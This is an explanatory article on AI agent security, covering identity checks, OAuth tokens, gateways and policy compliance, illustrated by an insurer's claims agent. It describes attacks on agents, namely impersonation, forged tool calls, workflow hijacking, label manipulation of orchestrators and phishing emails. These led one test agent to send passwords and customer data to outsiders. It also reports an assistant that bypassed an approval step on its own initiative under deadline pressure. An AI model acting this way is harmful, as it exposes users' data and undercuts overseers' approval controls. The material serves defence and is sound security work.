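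Nothing verified that the sender controlled the employee's account. A gateway in front of the agent's tools would probably have allowed the new account, because the request would have appeared to come from an administrator, and administrators may create accounts. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that an unauthenticated user could do anything the impersonated user was entitled to do. Strict rules would at least have limited the damage to what that user's role allowed, and a rule that no agent may grant administrator rights would have stopped AppOmni's demonstration.

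ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and, within a week of AppOmni's report, replaced the secret and removed the powerful agent. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported that nobody had yet seen the flaw exploited. AppOmni warns that companies may have built the same weakness into their own connections, and recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever the platform links an outside user to an account. AppOmni also called this the most severe AI-related vulnerability found so far, but that claim calls for some caution because AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow customers.

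### A stranger's request under the workflow's authority

An attacker may not need a false name. In September 2026, Noma Security described what it calls workflow identity hijacking. IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* gives the example of a company whose AI workflow answers emails to its public support address and can also read internal mail. An outsider emails the support address to ask for information from the finance director's most recent email, and receives it.

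The workflow runs under the account of the person who built it, or under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Either account may have permission to read the director's mail. The outsider has no such permission, but the workflow never checks who is asking. Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, distinguishes this from prompt injection, which changes how the model follows instructions. Here the model carries out an ordinary request as intended, using someone else's authority. In Alger's article, Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust calls this a confused deputy.

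A gateway that checks only the workflow's account can't detect the problem, because the account is genuine and is allowed to read the mail and send replies. A filter for suspicious text can't detect it either, since the request contains no trick. Smith adds that every line in the log records an authorised workflow completing an approved task.

Suppose the insurer let members email the claims agent with questions, and the agent ran under one service account with access to all files. A member could write under his real name and ask which treatments his former wife had claimed this year. The rule for `read_record` would allow the agent to open her file, because the service account may open any file. The rule for `send_email` would allow the reply, because he is also a member and his address is on file.

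Noma found this weakness in Google Workflows and reported it. IT Brew writes that, according to Noma, Google has confirmed a fix. Google acknowledges that automated flows authorised to act for a user can become key targets. It lists "identity isolation" and user confirmation among the defences of Studio, its product for building such flows.

Levi advises companies to have the workflow check the sender first and drop any email from outside the organisation. This would stop the outsider in the example, provided the mail system also detects forged sender addresses. It wouldn't stop a trainee at the same company from asking for the director's mail. The insurer couldn't use the check, because its members all write from outside. It would have to limit each request to the data its sender may see, which requires the gateway to identify the sender as well as the workflow.

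In Alger's article, Morey Haber, another BeyondTrust adviser, makes the broader proposal that no single workflow should be able to both retrieve sensitive data and answer outsiders. This would work for the finance director's mail, which a support workflow has no reason to read. It suits the insurer less well, because answering a member about a claim requires both.

This evidence shows how the mechanism works, but not how often it occurs. The people Alger quotes all work for companies that sell security products, and neither they nor IT Brew report how many workflows are exposed. But the mechanism requires only a shared account and a public mailbox, so a company can check whether it is exposed by listing who can send text to each of its workflows.

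### Tool calls that no model made

The agent's software executes a proposal on the assumption that the model wrote it. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported on flaws in products from AWS, Google and the web developer tools company Vercel, in which the software didn't verify this. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the founders of the company Stealth, presented the pattern as CoreBreak at the Black Hat security conference.

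The flaws differ in what an attacker needed and in severity, which is scored out of 10 below. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and executes its tool calls.

| Product | What the attacker needed | What the software failed to check | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's AgentCore harness | the right to send requests to the agent | whether the model or the requester had written a tool call | 8.6 | AWS rejects tool calls supplied by the requester |
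| Google's Agent Development Kit, approval of sensitive tools | a way to alter the session's history | whether an approval matched the original call | 9.3 | the software compares the tool and its arguments with the recorded call |
| Google's Agent Development Kit, resumed sessions | a way to submit messages containing tool calls, in a mode that is off by default | whether the user had written a tool call | no separate score | the software rejects tool calls in users' messages |
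| Vercel's harness packages for two coding agents | malicious code already running in the agent's sandbox | whether a request really came from the approved helper program | 6.3 | each request needs a one-time authorisation tied to a call the model made |

In the AWS case, the platform identified the user correctly. But the user passed as the model, because the harness treated a tool call the user had written as the model's decision. The model never ran, so its training, the warnings in its prompt and any filter on its input had no effect.

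A gateway could not have distinguished such a call from one produced by a model, since the two look the same. But the gateway's rules would still have applied, provided the call had to pass through it. The Hacker News notes that an attacker gains nothing beyond what the agent's tools can already do. At the insurer, a payment of 50,000 euros would still go to a handler for approval.

For payments within the rules, however, the insurer relies on the model to compare the invoice with the contract. Suppose members could talk to the claims agent through a web chat, and the chat had the same weakness as AWS's harness. A member could then submit a finished call to pay 480 euros on his own claim, and the payment software would execute it even though neither a person nor the model had read an invoice. The user would be properly signed in as a member, but the call would run with the agent's authority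 to pay.

Google's approval flaw allowed an attacker who could insert entries into the session's history to forge a person's confirmation. Developers can require this confirmation for a tool, as the insurer does for payments above 500 euros. As at ServiceNow, the system required approval but accepted it from the wrong source.

AWS fixed its managed service by 31 July 2026 without customers having to act, but it left similar behaviour in Strands, an open-source library that Ingber and Ivgi say the harness is built on. If the latest message in a conversation contains a tool call, Strands runs it without calling the model. A contributor proposed removing this shortcut in April, and the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. Ingber and Ivgi say that AWS considers this the customer's responsibility. AWS now tells developers in its documentation to build the message history from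 their own application and not from input that a caller can influence.

AWS's position has some merit, because a Strands application is exposed only if outsiders can submit structured messages or alter the stored history, and many applications may allow neither. But each developer now has to know about the shortcut and guard against it, whereas a check in the library would have protected every application. The advisories don't say whether anyone used any of these flaws against a real system before the fixes.

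### Labels that decide which agent gets the work

Agents also judge each other by name. In larger systems, an orchestrator agent divides a task among sub-agents. It sees a short description of each sub-agent, such as the model it runs on. An attacker who can change this description may obtain work, and the permissions that come with it, for a sub-agent that shouldn't have them.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, measured this with a benchmark of 1,890 tasks. In each task, the orchestrator chose among four sub-agents and had to authorise one for every file change, because it couldn't change files itself. One of the four had a hidden risky goal, such as carrying out an attack or ignoring its danger, while the others worked for the user. Mao and colleagues varied how each sub-agent appeared to the orchestrator: by model, by tier (a developer's top model or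 a cheaper one), or by family (whether it came from the same developer's line of models as the orchestrator). They ran eight models as orchestrators in three agent programs and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

Reversing the family labels had the largest effect. These results come from the eight models in one of the programs, OpenCode:

| Share of tasks in which | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
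|---|---|---|
| the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's answer | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| the risky sub-agent received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| its answer governed what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The label had a much larger effect on which sub-agents the orchestrator asked than on what the system finally did. But when another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky answer in an average of 72% of cases across all the systems.

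Mao and colleagues attribute the increase from 25.9% to 74.6% to the labels alone, but some of it may come from differences between the underlying models. Each risk scenario has 63 variants, which equals the number of combinations of seven ways of displaying identity, three risky goals and three rules on how many sub-agents to consult. Each combination is therefore tested with only one of the four groups of models, and in the examples they describe, the group changes along with the label. The scores are also open to some doubt because a language model assigned them, although they agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 96.

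The test of defences bears most directly on identity checks. With one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, Mao and colleagues tried hiding the labels and, separately, proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine. Hiding them improved 20 of 24 measurements, although the score for harm in the final state got slightly worse in two of the three programs. Proving them genuine made that score worse in all three. In OpenCode it rose from 17.6 to 24.1, where a higher score means more harm. Mao and colleagues explain that the proof made the label more convincing. The orchestrator apparently trusted a sub-agent's work more because its identity was proven, so the stronger authentication made its authorisation decisions worse.

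A gateway would usually detect none of this. If the insurer split the claims agent into an orchestrator and several sub-agents, the gateway would check whether the sub-agent calling `pay_claim` had permission to pay, but it would not receive the orchestrator's reason for choosing that sub-agent. A fixed rule allowing only one named sub-agent to pay would keep the orchestrator from handing payments to another one because of its label, as long as the gateway identified the sub-agent by something other than that label.

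### An email from a false colleague

Impersonation and prompt injection can be hard to tell apart when the deception arrives as text. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes how the security company Varonis tested such messages on Pinchy, an OpenClaw agent that read email. Pinchy had its own Gmail inbox, which held invented but realistic business data, including passwords and customer lists. Varonis ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, under two sets of instructions. According to *Susceptible to phishing attacks*, a news report on the experiment, the generic set contained default instructions and the strict set had explicit rules on detecting phishing and verifying identities.

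In the first test, someone emailed from an outside Gmail account, claiming to be "Dan", the team lead, and to need access to a test system because of an urgent fault. Pinchy searched the mailbox, found the passwords and access keys, and sent them to the outside address. In the second test, someone posing as a colleague working from home casually asked for the week's customer export, and Pinchy sent the details of 247 business customers. Pinchy failed both tests under both sets of instructions, although the strict set told it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

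Pinchy did better against technical tricks. When an email offered a gift card through a malicious link, Pinchy, under the generic instructions, opened the page and entered made-up login data before recognising the fraud. Under the strict instructions, it blocked the page immediately. In the last test, an application disguised as a timesheet program asked for access to the Google account. Under both sets of instructions, Pinchy visited the suspicious site to see where the sign-in process led, then stopped before granting access. GPT-5.4 was more cautious than Gemini about entering data on outside sites, but both models were equally susceptible to the false colleagues.

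Varonis calls the first two attacks agent phishing, meaning believable requests that succeed because the agent acts before verifying who asked. It distinguishes them from indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in data that the model processes. Varonis concedes that there is a grey area, since a request for passwords is also an instruction. Dan's email is also a prompt injection if the term covers any text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

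A more useful test keeps the text the same and changes the sender. Suppose the insurer's handlers are allowed to instruct the claims agent by email, and the agent receives the message "This is Petra from claims. I have checked claim 7731, please pay 480 euros today."

- If Petra wrote it, it is a legitimate instruction.
- If the member wrote it in Petra's name, it is impersonation. Every word is the same, and only the sender is false.
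- If Petra forwards the member's invoice and a hidden line in it orders the payment, it is injection. The sender is genuine, but the instruction isn't hers.
- If the member writes in his own name that any software reading the message must mark the claim as approved, it is also injection. Nobody has pretended to be anyone else, and the command would be improper from any member.

Some messages are both, such as an email in Petra's name with a hidden command in the attachment, but the distinction still matters when choosing a defence. A filter for injected commands can't distinguish the member's version of Petra's email from the genuine one, while checking the sender would expose it. The same check would pass Petra's forwarded invoice, since she really sent it, and an email from a thief who had taken over Dan's account. Even the real Dan might not be authorised to receive passwords by email,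 and checking his identity can't settle whether he is.

A gateway could have stopped both of Pinchy's failures without knowing who Dan was. The agent sent the data to outside addresses, and a gateway rule can check the recipient because it is an argument of the call. Varonis recommends requiring a person's approval before the agent writes to a new address. That rule would not protect the insurer's payments, because the false Petra doesn't need a reply. The money goes to the account on file, which belongs to the member who wrote the email.

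Varonis reports only four scenarios and gives no success rates over repeated runs, so its results can't show how often an agent would be deceived by such an email. They do show that an agent instructed to verify identities can still fail to do so. Pinchy's instructions included this rule and the email came from an outside address, but Pinchy sent the passwords with both models. Software that compared the sender's address with the staff directory would have found the mismatch before Dan's urgent request reached the model.

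## Proving who is calling and on whose behalf

Looking up a sender's address in the staff directory is a simple identity check. Most stronger checks come from standards that companies already use for websites and phone apps, and engineers are now extending those standards to agents.

Suppose Anna, a member, signs in on the insurer's website and submits an invoice for 180 euros, which the website files as claim 7731. Petra, a claims handler, signs in at work, checks the claim and asks the agent to pay it. The request goes from the agent to the gateway and then to the payment service. At each stage, someone could pretend to be someone else.

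### From the sign-in to the agent

Each sign-in gives the insurer an account identifier, such as member 20417 for Anna and employee 3318 for Petra. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, recommends using such identifiers throughout a workflow because they stay accurate when a display name changes. With this approach, an email signed "Petra from claims" doesn't count as a request from employee 3318, and neither does a message from a chat account renamed "Petra". The identifier doesn't help against a thief who has Petra's password, because the thief's requests carry her number.

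It also doesn't show whether Anna signed in herself. She may have given her password to her own AI assistant. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US government's standards institute, acknowledges that companies may struggle to tell such an assistant from a human customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is in the early stages of looking at ways to give these assistants credentials linked to their users.

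The claims agent needs an identity too. The quick solution is to let it use Petra's login. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules this out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), because the agent would inherit everything Petra can reach and nobody could tell its actions from hers. For him, the design depends on whether the agent does a job for the business or a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets for the whole company should act only as itself. An agent that works for one person should use its own identity and attach that person's identity to each request. It can then do only what both are allowed to do:

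permitted calls = calls permitted to the user ∩ calls permitted to the agent.

If Petra is allowed to change a member's bank account but the agent is not, the change fails when she requests it through the agent. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user from agents triggered by a schedule, an alarm or another agent.

A program can prove its identity through SPIFFE, a standard under which the computing platform checks which program it is running and issues that program a credential. A test script elsewhere on the insurer's network then can't impersonate the claims agent. But Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that SPIFFE identifies the running infrastructure and not the model, so the credential remains valid if someone swaps the agent's model for a malicious one. They propose adding a fingerprint of the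 model and a record of its behaviour to the agent's identity. The fingerprint would expose a swapped model but not an injected instruction, which leaves the model unchanged.

### One token with two names

The agent's software now holds Petra's sign-in token and a credential of its own. OAuth, the standard for giving a program limited access on a person's behalf, has an extension called Token Exchange that can combine them. The agent's software sends both to the sign-in service, which checks whether this agent may act for this user and returns a new token. With readable names in place of the codes in a real token, the result could look like this:

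```
{
  "iss": "insurer-sign-in",
  "sub": "employee-3318",
  "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" },
  "aud": "claims-gateway",
  "exp": "today, 09:45",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of the agent's public key" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "claim_payment",
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "identifier": "7731",
    "max_amount_eur": 180
  }]
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) signs the token, so any later change invalidates the signature. The subject (`sub`) is Petra, and the actor (`act`) is the agent working for her. The token expires (`exp`) after a few minutes.

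When a token names both the agent and its user, a service can treat the two differently. Vuppala's team tested an assistant that could file requests for access to data. When a tester mentioned that the data's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly, though nobody had attacked it. In the design Vuppala recommends, the application recognises that the assistant is the caller and refuses the direct grant, even though the user is properly signed in.

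The actor field therefore stops an agent from passing as its user. But the insurer has to require the field, because Token Exchange also allows tokens that name only the user. The standard also doesn't specify which tasks Petra may delegate, and naming both the user and the agent doesn't alone stop a thief from using a copied token.

### One recipient and one sender

The "audience" field (`aud`) identifies the only service that should accept the token. Suppose the insurer adds an outside tool that explains treatment codes. If the agent's software sends that tool a token that the gateway also accepts, the tool's operator can use it to impersonate the claims agent at the gateway. If each token is limited to one recipient, the operator receives a token that works only with the treatment-code tool.

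The gateway should exchange the caller's token for a second one that names the payment service as recipient and still identifies Petra and the agent. It shouldn't forward the original, because Thakker warns that a forwarded token can be stolen at every stop along the way. Even with the exchange, a thief can still use a stolen token at the service it was issued for.

Such thefts are a realistic danger. NIST notes that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A key-bound token works only together with a private key that the sender keeps. In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), one standard for this, the steps are:

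1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. The sign-in service puts a hash of the public key, a kind of fingerprint, into the token (`cnf`).
3. For each request, the agent's software signs a short message that contains the address of the service and the time.
4. The service checks that the signature matches the public key and that this key matches the token.

A thief who finds the token in a log lacks the private key and can't sign. An intruder who controls the agent's server can use the key there and still pass as the agent. Thakker also advises companies to check what is stored with a short-lived token. If the same server holds a refresh token, which can obtain new tokens, the agent effectively has a long-lived secret.

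The gateway could also keep the payment service's credentials away from the agent. According to Thakker, the strongest systems verify the agent, obtain a short-lived credential for each call and attach it to the outgoing request. This protects the credential, but the agent could still misuse the authority it carries. If the gateway attaches a credential to anything the agent requests, the gateway itself becomes a confused deputy.

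### One payment and one person's approval

The DPoP signature doesn't cover the amount or the claim number, so the token still has to limit what the sender can do with it. OAuth permissions are usually short labels called scopes, such as `email.send`. Surapani and colleagues object that such a label doesn't specify the task, the recipient or the limits on content. An agent with a scope called `claims.pay`, for example, could pay any claim.

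Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, replace the label with a structured description, which is the last field in the sample token. With this token, the payment service can refuse to pay claim 7732, or to pay more than 180 euros on claim 7731. Zhu and Wang's intent certificate sets similar limits, but it stays with the gateway, whereas the payment service receives this description in a signed token that it can check itself.

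These details stop a program that has taken over the agent from using Petra's request to make a different payment. But a thief who has gained access to her session can still request a payment on his own claim, and the sign-in service will issue a token that correctly describes that payment.

In Vuppala's design, each permission also covers only one submission. If the system saves a request but its reply gets lost, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The insurer needs the same rule for payments, or a lost reply could lead the agent to pay Anna twice.

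The remaining proof is a person's confirmation. Vuppala writes that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button, and recommends that higher-risk actions require something the agent can't produce. One option is a passkey, a private key on a person's phone or security key that signs only after she unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint or PIN. Petra's signed-in session may be enough for a payment of 180 euros. For the payments above 500 euros that the gateway escalates, requiring her passkey would stop a hijacked agent, or a thief who has only her token, from approving its own request.

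Chat-based agents make it easier to steal a user's password by asking her for it, and passkeys prevent this too. MCP lets a tool's server ask the user for more information in the middle of a task, and NIST warns that such a request could be used to obtain her password. Petra can't give away a passkey this way because, unlike a password or a six-digit code, it isn't something she types.

A passkey usually signs a random value, which shows only that its holder was present. To link the approval to one payment, the insurer has to derive this value from the claim number and amount and show both to Petra. Even then, a genuine handler can approve a payment because a letter has deceived her, or because she has had so many requests that she no longer reads them.

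### What the MCP revisions changed

The insurer can use these proofs only if its tools' servers check them. MCP's first specification, from November 2024, contained no rules on authorisation and left developers to choose their own method. Three revisions followed in 2025:

- The March revision introduced OAuth for servers that agents reach over a network. But every tool server that used it had to issue its own tokens, even if it sent users elsewhere to sign in. A company with one sign-in service and ten tool servers could end up with ten more issuers of tokens.
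- The June revision separated these roles. A tool server now only checks tokens and publishes which sign-in service issues them. The agent's software must name the server for which it wants a token, and that server must reject tokens meant for others. It also may not forward the token to another service.
- The November revision let servers ask for more permissions when a call needs them, so an agent can start with few. It also gave agent programs a new way to identify themselves, by pointing to a description on a website. This links the program's name to a domain, whereas many programs had previously registered under any name they chose.

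The June change matters most for the treatment-code tool because it adds a token's recipient to the standard. None of the three revisions required key-bound tokens or tokens that name both the user and the agent, so the insurer has to add both requirements itself.

Older servers lag partly because authorisation has remained optional in every version of MCP. When a connection opens, the agent's software and the server agree on a version that both support, so a server written for an earlier version can keep working and its owner may see no reason to change it. Servers that run on the user's own computer fall outside the OAuth rules and typically read a key from their settings.

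The number of tools makes this worse. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Some therefore predate the first authorisation rules, although the count doesn't show how many servers are still out of date. The insurer can test its own servers by sending each one a token issued for a different server. Any server that accepts the token hasn't implemented the June rule.

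### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to turn the separate standards into usable guidance. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply identity standards to agents. The request for comments, due by 2 April, drew more than 600 responses. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the proposal left out external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may cover them. Anna's own assistant would be one of these external agents.

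NIST also asked for views on securing agents more generally. According to an overview of the responses (Technology Policy Institute, 2026), a large group of respondents wants every agent to have its own verifiable credentials and limited permissions, with a way for others to revoke them at machine speed. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, cautioned that the identity systems agents depend on are still maturing. It sees a gap between what people expect of these systems and what companies have installed.

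In its August post, NIST argued that early agent projects were repeating old mistakes, such as shared logins, long-lived keys and overly broad access. It considers the essential remedies already available, including short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and a fixed recipient. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth, two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become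 involved when more is at stake. The component that decides what to attempt should be separate from the one that decides what is allowed, as it is with a gateway. The agent's actions should also be recorded in a log that the agent can't alter.

These principles go further than the February proposal because they cover both companies' agents and consumers' agents. But they were published in a blog post and aren't binding, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. NIST plans demonstrations for both kinds of use, followed by a practice guide with example systems and details of how to build them. Until that guide appears, the insurer has to work out how to combine the standards.

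### At the gateway or at every service

After the gateway approves a payment, the payment service can accept that decision or check the request again. Specialists disagree about how much the service should rely on the gateway's decision.

At a conference covered in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet recommended a gateway outside the agent and model that monitors all inputs and outputs and can interrupt access. This keeps the rules in one place and means that an old payment program doesn't have to handle tokens.

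The opposing view comes from zero trust, the principle that a request shouldn't be trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network. In TechRadar's *Why 'never trust, always verify'*, the security chief of Cato Networks, a network security company, argues that policies must protect every internal asset an agent can reach, not just the network's entry point. If the payment service accepts any request with the gateway's password, anyone who steals that password can pay any claim in any handler's name. Thakker similarly says that proxies that hold credentials concentrate an agent's authority.

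Fernandez and the Cato executive both work for companies that sell security products, so their preferences count for less than their reasons. Surapani and colleagues, who excluded vendor marketing from their review, compare six places for the check:

| Place | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Next to the model | Calls can reach tools by another route |
| In the software that runs the agents | Works only within one agent framework |
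| In a wrapper around each tool | Doesn't see the tool's hidden side effects |
| In a gateway | May not know the task or which untrusted text influenced the call |
| At the operating system's boundary | Controls files and networks, not the purpose of a payment |
| In the service itself | Often sees only who holds the credential |

Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers of checks because a check near the service is easier to enforce and harder to bypass than one near the model, but has less information about the task.

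The service lacks context mainly because systems discard it before the request arrives. If the gateway obtains a second token with Petra's identifier, the agent's name and the payment details, the payment service can check all of these, along with facts the gateway may not have, such as whether someone has already paid the claim. In Vuppala's design, the service that finally grants access takes the approved details from the workflow's record, never from the agent, and checks that the user is still eligible.

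The insurer could write its rules once and have both the gateway and the payment service check them through a shared external policy service. NIST points to AuthZEN, a specification for how a program asks such a service for a decision. Each check adds a short delay, and if the policy service failed, both the gateway and the payment service would stop.

For payments and medical records, the second check seems worth the added burden. It also removes much of the danger from calls that bypass the gateway, because a payment request sent directly from the agent's server would lack the second token and fail. For case notes, the insurer could reasonably rely on the gateway alone.

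### When one agent passes work to another

Checking the token becomes harder when several agents handle a request. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent with permission to summarise the invoices in a mailbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a finance agent without the restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid payment credential, so the payment tool executes the call.

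Surapani and colleagues would prevent this by requiring authority to narrow at each step. If *P*ₙ is the set of calls that agent *n* in the chain may make, then

*P*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ₙ.

This is the third of seven requirements they propose for agent authorisation. They also rated how well ten kinds of mechanism cover each one. The table gives their ratings for OAuth together with OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard built on it, and for the best of the ten.

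| Requirement | What it demands | OAuth and OpenID Connect | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | A verified chain of principals behind every call | Partial | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | Stated operations, resources, recipients, time limit and purpose | Substantial | Substantial |
| Narrowing | No agent passes on more authority than it received | None | Complete |
| Limits on combined effects | A limit on what separately permitted calls reveal together | None | Partial |
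| Validity in time | Authority that ends or changes with the task | Substantial | Substantial |
| Enforcement | An independent check before each call | None | Complete |
| Reliable records | Records that nobody can alter unnoticed | None | Substantial |

A "complete" rating applies only within a mechanism's own scope. Sandboxing, for instance, is rated complete for enforcement because it fully controls a program's access to its host computer, but it can't check whether a payment is authorised. Two of the researchers rated all 70 combinations independently and initially disagreed on nine. The ratings describe the reviewed literature, so a "none" doesn't prove that no solution exists elsewhere.

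Capabilities, the kind of reference that Hardy proposed against the confused deputy, get the complete rating for narrowing authority. Modern versions include tokens that let a holder add restrictions, but nobody can remove any. The insurer's main agent could take a token for claim 7731, add "read only" and give it to an agent that reads invoices. With Token Exchange, an agent can request a narrower token for the next agent, but the standard doesn't require this.

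Token Exchange can record a longer chain by placing one `act` field inside another. Under the standard, however, recipients must base access decisions only on the user and the current agent, and earlier agents are listed only for information. If an invoice reader with no right to pay passes a request to a payment agent, the payment service treats the request as coming from a permitted agent acting for Petra.

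Newer proposals combine identity, narrowed authority and a signed history in one token. Surapani and colleagues rate one family of these proposals as substantial for five of the seven requirements, the best overall coverage in their comparison. But the evidence for that family is limited to design arguments and prototypes within single organisations, while OAuth is in everyday use.

Delegation between organisations still raises several unsolved problems. When the insurer's agent passes part of a task to an agent at a clinic, the clinic may describe permissions in different terms, so its software can't verify that its agent has received narrower authority. Each organisation can check only its own part of the chain. If Petra cancels the task, the insurer can revoke its own token but may not be able to stop work that the clinic's agent has already started. A token can also outlast the task,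 so it may still allow a call that was justified at the start but no longer is many steps later.

Even within their own organisation, few companies seem able to trace all their agents' actions to a responsible person. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could do so across all their systems.

### A genuine agent with an injected instruction

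None of these proofs shows why the agent made a call. Thakker says neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. When Petra asks the agent to pay 180 euros on claim 7731, the token limits the damage because she set the amount before the agent acted.

A request to work through the morning's letters sets no amount, so the token has the same gap as an intent certificate. If a hidden instruction raises a claim from 180 to 480 euros, the agent's software requests a token to pay 480, and the sign-in service issues it because Petra is signed in and the amount is within the agent's limit. The gateway and the payment service both confirm that the user, agent, recipient and key are correct and that the amount matches the authorisation details. The insurer overpays by 300 euros without anyone having used a false identity.

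## When the gateway's rules differ from the written policy

The gateway can also apply its rules correctly and still let the insurer break its own policy. Suppose the claims manual requires a second handler to approve any claim above 300 euros, unless the case is urgent. The gateway lets the agent pay a non-urgent claim of 480 euros on Petra's request alone, because its payment rule escalates only amounts above 500 euros. The payment violates the manual even if the letter is honest and the amount is correct.

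A compliance gap is a difference between what the gateway enforces or records and what the law or the written policy requires. This gap isn't visible in the gateway's log, because the log records the payment as an ordinary allowed call.

### Three gaps from one sentence

In the simplest case, nobody has turned a clause of the written policy into a gateway rule, so the gateway can't flag the omission.

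Suppose an engineer now adds one:

```
pay_claim(claim, amount)
  escalate  if amount > 300 and not approved and not urgent
```

This rule misstates the manual's sentence in several ways. The manual's limit applies to claims, but the rule's limit applies to payments. If a member claims 450 euros and her contract covers 280, the manual requires a second handler and the rule doesn't. The rule also allows two payments of 240 euros on the same claim without a second handler. And if the software counts a confirmation from any handler as approval, Petra can approve her own request.

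The exception raises a different problem, because the gateway doesn't have the facts to tell whether a case is urgent. The engineer could add an "urgent" argument to `pay_claim`, but the model would fill it in, so a letter describing an emergency could switch off the second check. The gateway can't rely on the case notes either, because the agent can write them. A flag that only handlers can set would work, if the manual defines "urgent" clearly enough for two handlers to agree. If the engineer drops the exception instead, the rule becomes stricter than the manual, and a member who needs money for emergency surgery has to wait for a second handler.

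The insurer needs to know which kind of gap it has, because even a perfect translation can't supply a fact that no system records.

### Rules that depend on earlier events

A rule on single calls can't limit a total or require an earlier approval, because both depend on what happened before the call. A rule with memory takes the history as a further input:

decision = *f*(principal, action, resource, arguments, context, history).

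With this input, the engineer can write a better version:

```
pay_claim(claim, amount)
  total = amount + everything already paid on this claim
  escalate  if (total > 300 or the sum claimed > 300)
            and no handler has marked the case as urgent
            and there is no unused approval for this payment
                from a handler other than the principal
```

The last condition enforces separation of duties: the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. A daily limit also requires a record of earlier actions. To pay one member at most 2,000 euros a day, the gateway adds the new amount to the day's earlier payments and compares the sum with the limit. Other rules that depend on earlier actions require a certain sequence. In an example from *MANTRA* (2026), which generates compliance tests for agents, an agent may assign a warehouse worker to an order only after checking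 the inventory.

Requiring an unused confirmation prevents one approval from covering any number of later payments. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gateway that uses up a confirmation with each attempt, even a failed one. In one run, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the gateway blocked the agent's automatic retry. The agent then handed the customer over to a person. The rule is safe, but here it stopped a booking the customer wanted.

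The history also has to be complete. AWS's Dogwood starts a new count with each session, so a daily limit needs a record kept outside the session. The payment system's ledger would suit the insurer best, since it also includes payments that handlers make without the agent.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) object that most evaluations judge an agent's final answer, not how the agent produced it. They check the agent's trace, the sequence of its actions, against procedural rules. An agent that pays the right amount without a required second approval would pass a test of the result but fail this check.

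### Checking a whole plan

A gateway with memory still can't make the agent take a step that it omits. Software that checks a complete plan before anyone carries it out can add the missing step. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, tested this on 200 real incidents from the security team of a financial institution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 read each incident and proposed a sequence of actions for an analyst to review, choosing from a list of five. Each model did this once with the team's rules in its prompt and once without them, which produced 800 plans. The checking software then applied four rules:

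- If the records show a particular sign of remote control, the plan must isolate the computer from the network.
- The team must collect evidence before it restores a computer.
- Restoring a computer requires approval.
- Isolating a computer requires approval.

The software can insert missing steps and remove actions that lack approval. It only removed actions, because no incident or plan triggered the first two rules, which insert steps. It removed 431 restorations and 35 isolations, 466 actions in all. None of these was a step that the analysts had recorded for the same incident.

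An omitted clause and missing facts both affected this study. The rule on isolating computers was missing at first, and Barbieri and colleagues added it after an audit of all 200 incidents. Without it, the software would have let those 35 isolations through and reported no problem.

The incident files also contained no approval logs, so the software treated every restoration a model proposed as unapproved. It found no violations in the analysts' 200 plans, but only because a fixed table marked their isolations as approved and their records contained no restorations. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the analysts complied better than the models. Barbieri and colleagues also describe a milder setting that refers an unapproved action to a person, which seems better when an approval may exist elsewhere.

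The study gives a reason not to close gaps by adding the policy to the prompt. With the rules in the prompt, the share of GPT-5.2's plans with a violation fell from 54% to 47%, but Claude's rose from 36% to 87%. Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why. They tested only one wording, so the results are weak evidence about either model in general, but they show that a model can break rules more often when they are in its prompt.

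### Letting a model draft the rules

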